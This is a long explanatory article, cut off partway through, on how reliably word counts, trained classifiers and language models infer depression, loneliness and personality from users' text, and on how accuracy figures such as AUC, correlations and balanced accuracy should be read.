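# How Reliably Language Models Infer Users' Psychological States from Text, and Whether It Matters for Safety

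## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Inferring psychological states from text means estimating how the writer feels now or what they are like in general. Researchers began using computers for this in the 1960s, with programs that counted psychologically revealing words. For most of the time since, they needed a purpose-built word list or many labelled examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will estimate a stranger's mood or personality without either. People now write to these chatbots about their jobs, their partners and their distress.

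The accuracy of those opinions matters for AI safety. An assistant that recognises despair in a message could steer its author towards help, but a company that recognises loneliness in its users could exploit it. The users may never have agreed to either use. Both possibilities depend on what the system infers and how often it is right. We also have to define "right", because nobody can look up a person's true level of loneliness.

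### One message, read three ways

Suppose a user types this to an assistant: "Can you make this text to my boyfriend sound less needy? He hasn't replied since lunch. I've barely slept since I moved here, and I keep the TV on at dinner so the flat isn't so quiet."

Suppose a user writes that they are sleeping badly, have recently moved, live in a quiet flat, and are worried about an unanswered text. The bad sleep is a disclosure because the user states it. The move and the quiet flat suggest loneliness, which the user never mentions. Loneliness would therefore be an inferred psychological state, meaning a condition that changes over days or months. A bolder reader might infer from the worry about the text that the user generally fears partners will leave, which would be an inferred trait, meaning a lasting tendency.

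Each reading needs different evidence. To accept the disclosure, a researcher only has to understand the sentence correctly and believe the writer. To check the loneliness, the researcher needs an independent measure of it from about the same week. To establish the trait, the researcher would have to find the same worry in calmer months and probably with other partners. The writer of this message is tired, new in town and waiting for a reply, and almost anyone would worry if the boyfriend usually answers within five minutes.

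Disclosure and inference are hard to separate, and studies of accuracy often blur them. A user who mentions poor sleep has disclosed a fact that is also a standard symptom of depression. The test messages in *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) restate questionnaire items in the first person, for example "I've been getting little enjoyment from activities I usually like". A model that finds depression in that message is mostly reading what the user disclosed, not inferring it. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disclosure, which is what users communicate, from exposure, which is what a system can recover from it. In that study, one language model played users who treat personal details as private by default, and a separate model could still recover a third or more of each user's profile.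 The first model had the profile when it wrote each user's messages, so that figure may not hold for real people.

### The questionnaires that serve as the yardstick

Researchers check a prediction against a criterion, which is usually a questionnaire score and sometimes a diagnosis. Four questionnaires cover most of the ground.

Depression is commonly measured with the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams tested on 6,000 patients in American clinics in *The PHQ-9* (2001). Its nine items match the nine symptoms of depression in the American psychiatric manual of the time, including low mood, loss of interest and thoughts of being better off dead. Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, so the questionnaire measures a state. Each rating runs from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals range from 0 to 27, with thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and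 20 for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression.

The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 items, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Respondents answer each from 1 to 4, nine items are reverse-scored, and totals range from 20 to 80. Psychologists still dispute whether the scale measures one thing or several, as *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women* recounts. One version, which *Beyond contextual stressors* applies to prison officers, has a separate "trait loneliness" component, whose items correlated only weakly with one another in that sample. Loneliness is hard to classify as either a state or a trait, because some people are lonely after a move and others have been lonely for as long as they can remember.

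Personality research mostly uses the Big Five, the broad traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this scheme came from language. From the 1930s onwards, psychologists gathered thousands of words for describing people, collected ratings on them and looked for groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. The Big Five Inventory is a widely used questionnaire for these traits. The original version has 44 short phrases, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them.

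Attachment research studies how people feel and behave in close relationships. The revised Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire has 36 items rated from 1 to 7, half measuring attachment anxiety and half attachment avoidance. Anxiety is concern about abandonment and rejection, and *Untangling Relational Ties* gives the sample item "I often worry that my partner will not want to stay with me". Avoidance is discomfort with closeness and with depending on someone. The two are scored separately and need not go together. They were nearly unrelated in the sample of *Neural basis underlying the trait of attachment anxiety and avoidance*. "An anxious attachment style" therefore means a high score on the anxiety dimension, on which people differ by degree.

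All four rest on self-report. A questionnaire records how people describe themselves, using the same items for everyone and, for the PHQ-9, a stated period. An ordinary message, by contrast, may cover an hour or a decade, and its author chose the topic. Self-reports can still be inaccurate because people under-report what carries stigma and may lack accurate insight into their own states, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models*, a survey of the field. A high PHQ-9 score is also not a diagnosis. Kroenke and colleagues expected a clinician to rule out physical illness, ordinary bereavement and a history of mania first. Interviews don't fully solve the problem, because trained clinicians regularly disagree about the same patient (Chen et al., 2026).

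How well a self-report questionnaire serves as the standard for accuracy depends on the construct. Loneliness is a feeling about one's own relationships, so it is hard to see who could overrule the person who has it. A diagnosis of depressive disorder includes claims about duration and cause that an outsider can reasonably dispute. Friends can plausibly claim to know someone's personality better than that person does. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, puts the usual correlation between people's own ratings and those of someone who knows them well at about .50, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. A text model could in principle disagree with the questionnaire and be right, but a study that uses the questionnaire as its criterion will count that as a mistake.

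### Three families of method

The oldest approach counts words in fixed categories. The General Inquirer, a program from the 1960s, did this and inspired Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which dates from the 1990s and remains the best-known tool of its kind. LIWC has word lists for categories such as first-person pronouns or negative emotion, and it reports the percentage of a text that falls in each. The message above has 37 words, of which four are "I", "I've" or "my", so its rate of I-talk is about 11%. This figure is easy to check and reproduce, but word counts ignore context. A list that includes "needy" would count the word even though the user asked to sound *less* needy, and the method can't interpret details such as the TV at dinner.

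A second family of methods trains a statistical model on labelled text. Researchers collect writing from people whose questionnaire scores or diagnoses they know, convert it into numbers, and fit a model to predict the label from them. They then test the model on people whose writing was not used in training, because a model can fit its training data very closely and fail on everyone else. Such models pick up patterns that no one thought to put on a word list, including some that have nothing to do with the condition. Bonnin, in *From prediction to measurement*, warns that a model trained to detect depression may pick up gender or social class instead, where these are correlated with depression in the training data. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, add that a text may also reflect topic, genre and habits of style. If annotators labelled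 posts by how depressed they sounded, the model learns to predict the annotators' impressions rather than whether the writers were depressed.

With a large language model, a researcher can skip the labelled examples and ask the model to rate the loneliness of a message's author from 1 to 10. This is called zero-shot judgement. The model draws on what it learned about lonely people in its general training, so it can use clues such as the television and the word "less". *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of this method. In one, the model reads existing text, such as a diary or social media posts. In the other, it conducts an interview and chooses its own questions. An assistant in ordinary conversation falls somewhere between, because it can ask a follow-up question but the user came for help with a text message.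 The survey lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt among the main unsolved problems. Zero-shot judgement also still needs a criterion, so someone has to compare the model's ratings with scores from real people.

### Reliable and valid

A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if that answer is right. Counting the pronouns in a text gives the same result every time, but this doesn't show whether pronoun use reveals depression. A language model may rate a user's loneliness as 7 and then, after a trivial change to the prompt, as 4, in which case at least one rating is wrong.

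Questionnaire designers routinely check both reliability and validity. For reliability, they test whether the items agree with one another, usually with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha that approaches 1 as agreement increases, and whether scores hold steady when people answer again. For the PHQ-9, Kroenke and colleagues found an alpha of .86 to .89, and a correlation of .84 between the patient's form and a telephone interview within 48 hours. Validity takes longer to establish. The items should cover the whole condition, and the score should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same thing than with measures of different things. Low and colleagues complain that researchers skip most of these checks for text models and report only how well the model reproduces human labels, a double standard that psychologists have named "psychometric bias". The complaint seems fair, because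 a model that tracks general misery could do well at predicting depression scores, and only a test against anxiety or loneliness scores would reveal this.

### Scoring yes-or-no judgements

Many studies ask whether a person is a case or not. Kroenke and colleagues published enough detail on the PHQ-9 to show how the standard measures work. Mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients without seeing their scores, and diagnosed major depression in 41. Take a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as a flag:

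| | Major depression | No major depression |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10 or more) | 36 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 472 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 36 of 41 people with major depression, or 88%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 472 of 539, also 88%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 36 of 103, or 35%. It is much lower than the other two because the base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the group, was only 7%. About half of the 67 people flagged incorrectly had a milder depressive disorder.

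Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is badly misleading in a group where only 7% of patients have depression. The PHQ-9 classifies 88% of these patients correctly, while a rule that flags nobody classifies 93% correctly but misses every case. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this. On that measure the PHQ-9 scores 88% and the rule that flags nobody scores 50%, the same as guessing.

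All of these figures depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 15, the PHQ-9's positive predictive value rises to 51%, but its sensitivity drops to 68%. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The PHQ-9's AUC was 0.95. But a working system needs a threshold, and AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

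### Two ways to read a correlation

When both the prediction and the criterion are scores on a scale, researchers report the correlation, r, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Few people know what an r of .3 means for a single user. Two translations make it easier to interpret, and both assume that scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

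One of them, which goes back to Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, concerns putting people in order. Pick two people at random and subtract one's scores from the other's, on the text prediction and again on the questionnaire. The model has ordered the pair correctly if both differences have the same sign. For normal scores the chance of that is

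1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. An r of 0 gives 50%, a coin toss. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, show that for a positive r the same number is the chance that someone with an above-average prediction really is above average. It resembles an AUC but is not one, because here both people come from the whole group and may be nearly alike.

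The other way to translate r is into the size of the error for one person. Without any text, the best guess for anybody is the group average, and the errors spread as widely as the scores do. A prediction that correlates with the scores at r shrinks that spread to √(1−r²) times its original size. *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, 2024) recommends reporting this reduction. Suppose an extraversion scale has a standard deviation of 10 points. Guessing the average puts 95% of people within 19.6 points of the guess. A text model with an r of .44 narrows that to 17.6 points.

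| r | Chance of ordering two people correctly | Spread of error removed |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 53% | 0.5% |
| .29 | 59% | 4% |
| .44 | 65% | 10% |
| .50 | 67% | 13% |
| .70 | 75% | 29% |
| .90 | 86% | 56% |

Mõttus gives some reference points for the lower rows. Two different questionnaires for the same trait correlate at about .70, and scores on a well-made test taken twice within two weeks correlate at close to .90. Most correlations in psychology fall between .15 and .25. By his reckoning, more than half of people high in x are also high in y only when r exceeds .40.

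Weak correlations can still matter to someone who acts on large numbers of people. If a company sorts a million users by predicted loneliness, and the predictions correlate with actual loneliness at r = .29, it will be wrong about many of them, but its top group will still be lonelier on average than its bottom group. That may be accurate enough for choosing an advertisement's audience, but the same errors would be unacceptable in a decision about one user's care.

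The normality assumption is reasonable for most personality scales but poor for the PHQ-9 outside psychiatric settings. Of the 580 interviewed patients, 357 scored between 0 and 4, at the bottom of the scale, so the table is only a rough guide for depression scores.

### The questionnaire's own error

Noise in questionnaire scores limits how closely a text model's predictions can correlate with them. In classical test theory, the observed correlation equals the correlation between the true quantities multiplied by √(reliability of the prediction × reliability of the questionnaire). *Beyond contextual stressors* cites a retest correlation of .73 for the UCLA loneliness scale. If that is the scale's reliability, even a perfect prediction of loneliness from text would correlate with the score at only √.73, or about .85. An observed correlation of .44 would then correspond to a correlation of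 about .52 with loneliness itself.

That correction is easy to overdo. People's loneliness changes between two sittings, so a retest correlation below 1 reflects both real change and measurement error. Mõttus adds that adjusting a correlation afterwards does not make any individual's score more accurate. Errors can also raise the correlation. The same person writes the messages and fills in the questionnaire, and someone who plays down their troubles may well do it in both. Some of the agreement between the two will then reflect how the person presents themselves.

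## Word counts as signs of depression

One of the oldest claims about language and depression is that depressed people say "I" more often. Clinicians had reported it by 1981, and psychologists have since tested it on thousands of people. The link is real but very weak, and it may reflect distress in general more than depression.

### How a program produces the score

A LIWC score is the percentage of a text's words that appear on one of the program's lists. The first-person singular list contains "I", "me", "mine", "my", "myself" and contractions such as "I'm" and "I've", as Tølbøll (2019) explains in *Linguistic features in depression*. A word can be on more than one list. "Sad", for example, raises both the sadness and negative-emotion scores, because the sadness list is part of the negative-emotion list.

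Matthias Mehl, a psychologist who studies I-talk, gives rough figures in Blue (2018), *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress*. The average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, of which about 1,400, or 9%, are first-person singular pronouns. People prone to distress may reach 2,000, which would be 12.5% of the same total. The message about the boyfriend scored 11%. With "since moving here" in place of "since I moved here", it would have scored 8%, below the average. Small changes in wording can shift percentages this much in short texts, so researchers usually discard the shortest ones. The studies below set minimum lengths ranging from 25 to 200 words.

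### Why depressed people might say "I" more

The prediction came from a theory that Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg published in 1987. In their theory, people who lose someone on whom much of their self-esteem rested, such as a partner, focus on themselves to come to terms with the loss. Some can't stop. They set themselves standards they can't meet, feel worse for failing, and keep focusing on themselves. If this shows in their speech, they should use more I-talk.

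In his 1967 cognitive theory, Aaron Beck argued that depressed people filter out whatever doesn't fit a negative view of themselves, the world and the future. This led to the prediction that they would use more negative emotion words and fewer positive ones.

*Language use of depressed and depression-vulnerable college students* (Rude, Gortner and Pennebaker, 2004) tested both ideas on essays about starting university. The 31 currently depressed students used more I-talk, more negative emotion words and slightly fewer positive ones than the 67 who had never been depressed. Many researchers copied the design, often with fewer people. One study from 2005 compared 18 depressed students with 17 others. Several of these studies found no pronoun effect, as expected with such small samples if the true effect is weak.

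### Pooling the results

*A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations from 3,758 people and found an average of r = .13, with a 95% confidence interval of .10 to .16. It included many unpublished results from other researchers, which matters because journals prefer positive findings, so an average of published studies alone can be too high. The published and unpublished correlations did not differ reliably, and neither did those for men and women.

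In *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, Tackman and colleagues (2019) preregistered their analysis plan and pooled data on 4,754 people from six labs in the United States and Germany. They found a correlation of r = .10, with an interval of .07 to .13, between depression and the use of first-person singular pronouns. The link appeared when people wrote or spoke about personal matters, their identity or their thoughts at that moment, but not in impersonal tasks such as describing a picture. Much of what people type to an assistant, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet, is similarly impersonal. The link held for "I" and "me" but not for "my", perhaps because "my" directs attention to some other person or object.

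Tølbøll's own meta-analysis found a higher correlation of .19, but with a wide interval of .10 to .27. It included 12 mostly small studies, and in some of them participants wrote about very personal topics, such as a serious loss. The .10 from Tackman and colleagues is probably the best single estimate, because they had the largest sample and fixed their plan beforehand.

Papers from August and September 2026 still cite these figures. The largest recent review, *From linguistic analyses to large language models* (2026), covers 180 studies but maps their methods and does not calculate a new average. Only 20.5% of those studies used gold-standard diagnostic tools, and most relied on self-report scales with inconsistent cut-offs, which is a reason for caution about the whole literature.

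### Depression or distress in general?

People with high depression scores also tend to score high on negative emotionality, a lasting tendency to become upset, anxious or angry easily. It is essentially the Big Five trait of neuroticism. Depression might therefore correlate with I-talk only because both correlate with this broader trait.

To test this, a researcher can compare people who have the same level of negative emotionality and ask whether the more depressed among them still say "I" more. The partial correlation is a standard way to do so:

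(r_DI − r_DN × r_IN) / √((1 − r_DN²)(1 − r_IN²))

In an invented example, depression correlates with I-talk at .10, negative emotionality correlates with I-talk at .13, and depression and negative emotionality correlate with each other at .60. Holding negative emotionality constant lowers depression's correlation with I-talk to about .03, while holding depression constant lowers negative emotionality's correlation with I-talk only to about .09.

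Tackman and colleagues found that the link between I-talk and depression shrank substantially once they controlled for negative emotionality, while the link between I-talk and negative emotionality survived a control for depression. They concluded that I-talk is better understood as a sign of proneness to distress. Someone who says "I" a lot may be depressed, but may equally be anxious or angry, or may get upset easily but be fine at the moment. On this reading, I-talk mostly reflects a lasting trait, whereas a depression screening system is meant to detect a current state.

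The test isn't conclusive. Low mood is part of negative emotionality, so holding that trait constant also removes some of the depression. In the invented example, the whole asymmetry came from a gap of only .03 between two small correlations, which could arise because one questionnaire is less noisy than the other.

The best evidence for a more specific link comes from Stade, Ungar and colleagues (2023), in *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*. They interviewed 486 people about recent problems in their lives. Of these, 228 were in a major depressive episode and 273 had generalised anxiety disorder, with 167 in both groups. Trained interviewers rated the severity of each condition separately, which avoids relying on self-report scales that often pick up general distress. When Stade and colleagues controlled for anxiety, I-talk was still associated with depression,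 and they judged it relatively specific to depression. But they controlled for the severity of one anxiety disorder and not for the underlying trait, so their result does not directly contradict Tackman and colleagues' result.

Other findings favour the general interpretation. In *Me, myself, and I*, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) asked patients with anorexia to recall negative memories, and I-talk rose with symptoms of both depression and anxiety. The same pattern appeared in people without depression but not in two samples of depressed patients. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* links more I-talk in young people's messages to a crisis chat service with psychiatric symptoms of any kind.

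I-talk may also rise simply because people have troubles to talk about. *Linguistic Self-Focus, Depression, and Life Stress in Adolescents* (DeLap, Chang and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 241 adolescents about life stress. I-talk correlated with the adolescents' self-reported depression, but not with interviewers' ratings of it. It also correlated with the amount of stress they had faced, and most of the associations disappeared in further checks, such as controlling for that stress.

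### The topic matters more than the mood

Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, measured the effect of topic by randomly assigning 457 students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of. Depressive symptoms correlated with I-talk (the use of first-person singular pronouns) at .15 in the sad stories and at −.05, effectively zero, in the happy ones.

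The depression effect in their data is also small. In the sad stories, I-talk averaged 10.5% of words, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. At r = .15, a student one standard deviation above average in depression would score about 0.6 points higher, which is less than one extra pronoun in a 120-word story. Writing about a sad event instead of a happy one raised I-talk by 2.3 points, nearly four times as much. Anyone who compares two people's pronouns without knowing what they were writing about will therefore mostly be measuring the topic.

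*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) found a similar pattern in recordings of ordinary medical appointments. Depressed patients used more first-person singular pronouns than other patients, but so did the clinicians talking to them. The clinicians presumably weren't depressed, so something about these conversations seems to lead both people to say "I" more often.

The speaker's background matters too. *The story of "I" tracking* (Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports more I-talk among women, younger people and people of lower status. Edwards and Holtzman thought the marker useful across demographic groups, but Tuck and colleagues cite later work that linked I-talk to depression in White social media users and not in Black users.

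The link between I-talk and depression may not hold in every language either. Turkish speakers often leave out the word for "I" because the verb ending already shows who is speaking. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted first-person verb forms as well as pronouns. As expected, the count was higher when adolescents wrote about themselves than when they wrote about their families, but it had no relation to depression (r = −.01). Korean speakers also drop pronouns, and *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link in patients with bipolar disorder. By contrast, *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found more I-talk among students with depressive symptoms when they recalled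 negative memories. The Turkish and Korean samples consisted entirely of patients, which could also have hidden a small effect.

### Emotion words

Emotion words seem like a more obvious sign of depression than pronouns. They are also closer to disclosure, because a person who writes "I feel hopeless" is telling the reader their mood. Tølbøll compared the two kinds of word in the same meta-analysis. For the studies that compared depressed people with healthy ones, Tølbøll reports Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. The middle column below gives the AUC calculated from d, assuming that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

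| Word category | Depressed vs healthy (d) | Equivalent AUC | Correlation with severity (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | 0.44 | 0.62 | .19 |
| Negative emotion | 0.72 | 0.69 | .12 |
| Positive emotion | −0.38 | 0.61 (fewer words) | −.21 |

Negative emotion words look like the best marker in the first column and the worst in the last. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about .34, almost three times the .12 that Tølbøll found. For the other two categories, the same conversion gives .21 and −.19, close to the measured values. Publication bias is a likelier explanation for the gap than the one Tølbøll suggests, that comparing depressed with healthy people will show differences that finer gradations of severity do not. Tølbøll's explanation should apply to all three categories, but the statistical signs of publication bias appeared in the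 six studies behind the 0.72 and in none of the other comparisons. The true advantage of negative emotion words over pronouns may be slight. Tackman's team found that negative emotionality correlated only a little more strongly with negative emotion words than with I-talk.

A well-chosen writing prompt can produce a stronger correlation. Albayrak and colleagues gave 445 adolescents at Turkish psychiatric clinics 24 unfinished sentences to complete, such as "My mother…" and "I wish I…". Each adolescent wrote only 67 words on average, yet the use of negative emotion words correlated with depression scores at .35. The correlation was similar at all three clinics.

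These words aren't specific to depression either. In the Turkish sample, they also correlated with conduct problems, at .25, and anger words tracked depression about as closely as sadness words did. Stade and colleagues found that negative emotion words in general were relatively specific to anxiety, while sadness words and a lack of positive emotion pointed to depression. A program that measures depression by counting all negative words would therefore confuse the two conditions.

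### What a count says about one person

An effect can replicate well and still be nearly useless for judging individuals. A correlation of .10 means that I-talk accounts for 1% of the variation in depression scores, and that using it to guess which of two randomly chosen people has the higher score would be right 53% of the time. A reliable correlation of .10 is still useful to a psychologist testing the self-focus theory, because it supports the predicted direction of the effect. It also suggests that self-focus, at least as measured by pronouns, is a small part of depression.

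I-talk would screen for depression much less well than the PHQ-9. In the clinic sample described earlier, a PHQ-9 threshold of 10 identified 36 of the 41 patients with major depression and raised 67 false alarms. Suppose the doctors had used I-talk instead, that scores were normally distributed, and that depressed and healthy people differed by 0.44 standard deviations, Tølbøll's fairly generous estimate. At a threshold that raised the same 67 false alarms, I-talk would have identified about 10 of the 41, compared with 5 if the doctors had flagged patients at random at that rate. Albayrak and colleagues also consider their emotion words too weak for screening or diagnosing individuals.

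Comparing each person's writing over time might work better. Someone's age, sex and habits of speech change little from month to month, so a rise in their I-talk could mean more than a high level does. Tuck and colleagues suggest that therapists could track clients' writing for such changes, but add that researchers still need to test whether the writing changes as depression lifts. But Izabela Kaźmierczak and colleagues, whose work PsyPost describes in *Language use predicts depression and anxiety severity over time*, found that people who generally used more negative emotion words had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, and that this overall level was more strongly related to symptoms than changes in it were. If the same is true of pronouns, word counts will be more useful for identifying people who are prone to distress than for detecting when one of them gets worse.

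## Models that detect depression in text

A count of first-person pronouns barely distinguishes depressed people from others, but a trained model can combine it with thousands of other features of a person's writing. On average, published models correctly classify people as depressed or not depressed about 80% of the time. That average makes the technology look better than it is, because accuracy is an easy measure to do well on and many of the models used clues that wouldn't be available in ordinary use.

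### Building a model, step by step

*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known study. Text and a trustworthy label are hard to get for the same people, so the researchers asked patients at an emergency department in a large American city to share both their Facebook histories and their medical records. Nearly 1,200 agreed, according to Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses* (2018), and 114 of them had a recorded diagnosis of depression. The researchers matched each of the 114 with five randomly chosen patients who had no such diagnosis, to imitate how common depression is in the population. They ended up with 683 people and 524,292 posts.

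The label was a diagnosis code in the medical record. For each depressed patient, the researchers used only posts from before the code first appeared, and they applied the same cut-off date to the five matched patients. This should have excluded most posts about the diagnosis itself.

Next they counted how often each person used each word and two-word phrase, and used an algorithm to group words that tend to occur together into 200 topics, one of which contained "tears", "cry" and "pain". They then fitted a model that estimates the probability of depression from these frequencies. To test it, they divided the patients into ten groups, fitted the model on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this for every group, so that each prediction came from a model fitted without that patient's data.

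The AUC was 0.69. Demographic characteristics alone reached 0.57, and the length and frequency of posts reached 0.59.

Eichstaedt and colleagues also tested how early the signs appear. For the 307 patients who had written enough, they ran the model separately on six-month stretches of posts. The AUC was 0.72 for posts from the last six months before the diagnosis and 0.62 for posts from three to nine months before. Doctors often record depression late, so some of these patients were probably already depressed when they wrote the posts, and the second figure may not show how well the model predicts depression three months before it begins.

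The paper describes the model as about as accurate as a screening questionnaire. Eichstaedt and colleagues took their figures for questionnaires from a study that compared the answers of 1,551 elderly adults with their insurance claims, which show only whether a doctor recorded depression. Doctors miss many cases, and when a questionnaire correctly identifies one of those, the comparison counts it as a mistake. This makes questionnaires look less accurate than they do against diagnostic interviews, where the PHQ-9 reached an AUC of 0.95. Facebook posts and questionnaires therefore seem about equally good at predicting whether doctors record depression, though they were tested in quite different groups of people.

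That criterion may also have shaped what the model learned. I-talk was among the strongest signs of a later diagnosis, with a standardised coefficient of .19, but a topic containing "hospital", "pain" and "surgery" was slightly stronger at .20. Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that depressed people visit emergency departments more often. The link could also arise because people who see more doctors have more chances to have depression recorded, in which case the model is partly predicting contact with hospitals.

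Results from Facebook are also modest when the criterion is a questionnaire score. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a correlation of .39 for 1,000 users. In *Head versus heart*, the best single model's predictions from people's posts correlated .31 with their depression scores. That model used BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers that reflect each word's context. But age and gender alone reached .25, and adding BERT raised this only to .32. By the conversion given earlier, the chance of correctly ordering two people by their depression scores rose from 58% to 60%.

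### What the average study finds

Other researchers have trained models on interviews, diaries, text messages and answers to set questions. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, pooled these results at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts. They left out studies that relied only on social media. Their review came out as a preprint in November 2025 and then in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. The preprint gives these averages:

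| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .80 | .76 to .83 | 43 |
| Positive predictive value | .78 | .72 to .83 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | .76 | .68 to .83 | 33 |
| AUC | .79 | .70 to .85 | 14 |
| Balanced accuracy | .71 | .63 to .78 | 16 |

Average balanced accuracy is nine points lower than average plain accuracy. Part of the gap arises because a model can raise its plain accuracy just by favouring the larger group. The rest may arise because the two averages cover different studies, as only 16 studies reported enough detail to calculate balanced accuracy.

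Even .71 is probably too high, because Fisher and colleagues took the best-performing model from each study. Suppose researchers test ten models on the same 100 people, and each model would classify about 75% of people correctly in the long run. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 82% by luck. Models trained on the same data make similar errors, so the real boost is smaller, but choosing the best model still raises the average.

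Many of the studies also use the same data. Of the 129 results in the review, 73 came from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC) or datasets derived from it. The main version has 189 interviews and the extended one has 275. Fisher and colleagues used only one result per dataset for their averages, so DAIC's popularity doesn't directly distort them. But much of what researchers believe about which methods work comes from the same few hundred Americans.

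Accuracies in the other datasets ranged from 53% to 99%. Fisher and colleagues tested factors that might explain this variation one at a time, and only the source of the text explained a significant part of it. Models averaged 84% on clinical interviews, 75% on answers to open-ended questions and 70% on conversations with therapists, though the last figure comes from only two studies. Clinical interviewers ask directly about mood and sleep, so people disclose a lot in these interviews.

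### High accuracy from a nearly useless model

A model can have high accuracy and still miss most cases. One model in the review, tested on cancer patients' emails, had an accuracy of 92.5% but an AUC of 0.54 and a sensitivity of 13%.

*Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* (de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict which patients would be diagnosed with depression within a month of starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy. In the test set, 156 of the 5,387 patients were diagnosed. At a threshold of 3% predicted risk, the model that used patients' emails flagged 289 patients, 20 of whom later received the diagnosis. Nearly all of its correct predictions were for the 4,962 patients it didn't flag and who weren't diagnosed. Flagging nobody would have been correct for 97% of patients.

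Fisher and colleagues' table lists a positive predictive value of .925 for this model, which is incompatible with the F1 score of .09 in the same row. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so a score that low requires at least one of them to be very low. The true positive predictive value was 20 out of 289, or .07, and the table seems to list the model's accuracy in its place. If the pooled value of .78 includes this error and weights the studies about equally, correcting it would lower the pooled value to roughly .75.

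The email model had little text to analyze because three-quarters of the patients had sent no email in the month before treatment, and the rest had sent short medical questions to their care team. De Hond and colleagues got an AUC of 0.74 using only non-text data from hospital records, such as age and earlier antidepressant prescriptions, and adding the emails didn't improve it.

### Labels that come from the text itself

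De Hond's team at least checked its predictions against diagnoses. Many researchers take their labels from the same text that the model reads. Suppose a researcher labels every post containing "depressed" or "hopeless" as written by a depressed person, trains a model on these labels, and tests it on other posts labelled the same way. The model could get a perfect score just by detecting those two words. It would classify someone who writes "my sister is depressed" as depressed, and the test would count this as correct.

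Asking annotators to judge the posts makes the rule less crude, but the model still learns to predict only the annotators' impressions. Fisher and colleagues excluded studies based only on social media partly for this reason.

Unverified labels for depression are very common in this research. For their meta-analysis, *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) accepted only clinical diagnoses and PHQ-9 scores as labels. This standard ruled out 253 of the 440 papers they could assess in full. Some of those papers used keyword matching, and others relied on users who announced online that they were depressed. Such announcements may well be true, but people who make them probably write differently from depressed people who tell nobody.

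In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala and colleagues trained models to detect schizophrenia using proxy labels, such as users' own statements that they had the condition. The models did well on people labelled in the same way and poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis.

A milder form of circularity can affect clinical studies too. If a clinician rates someone's depression from an interview and the model then reads the transcript, the model has the same answers that the clinician scored. A good result shows that the model can imitate the clinician's scoring, which is useful, but doesn't show that it could detect depression in an ordinary conversation.

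### Models that read the interviewer

DAIC avoids circular labels because its participants filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-item version of the PHQ-9, but it has a different flaw. In the main version, DAIC-WOZ, the interviewer is an animated character called Ellie. A person in another room controls her by choosing from 191 prompts. Some researchers have given their models both sides of the transcript, on the theory that Ellie's questions help make sense of the answers.

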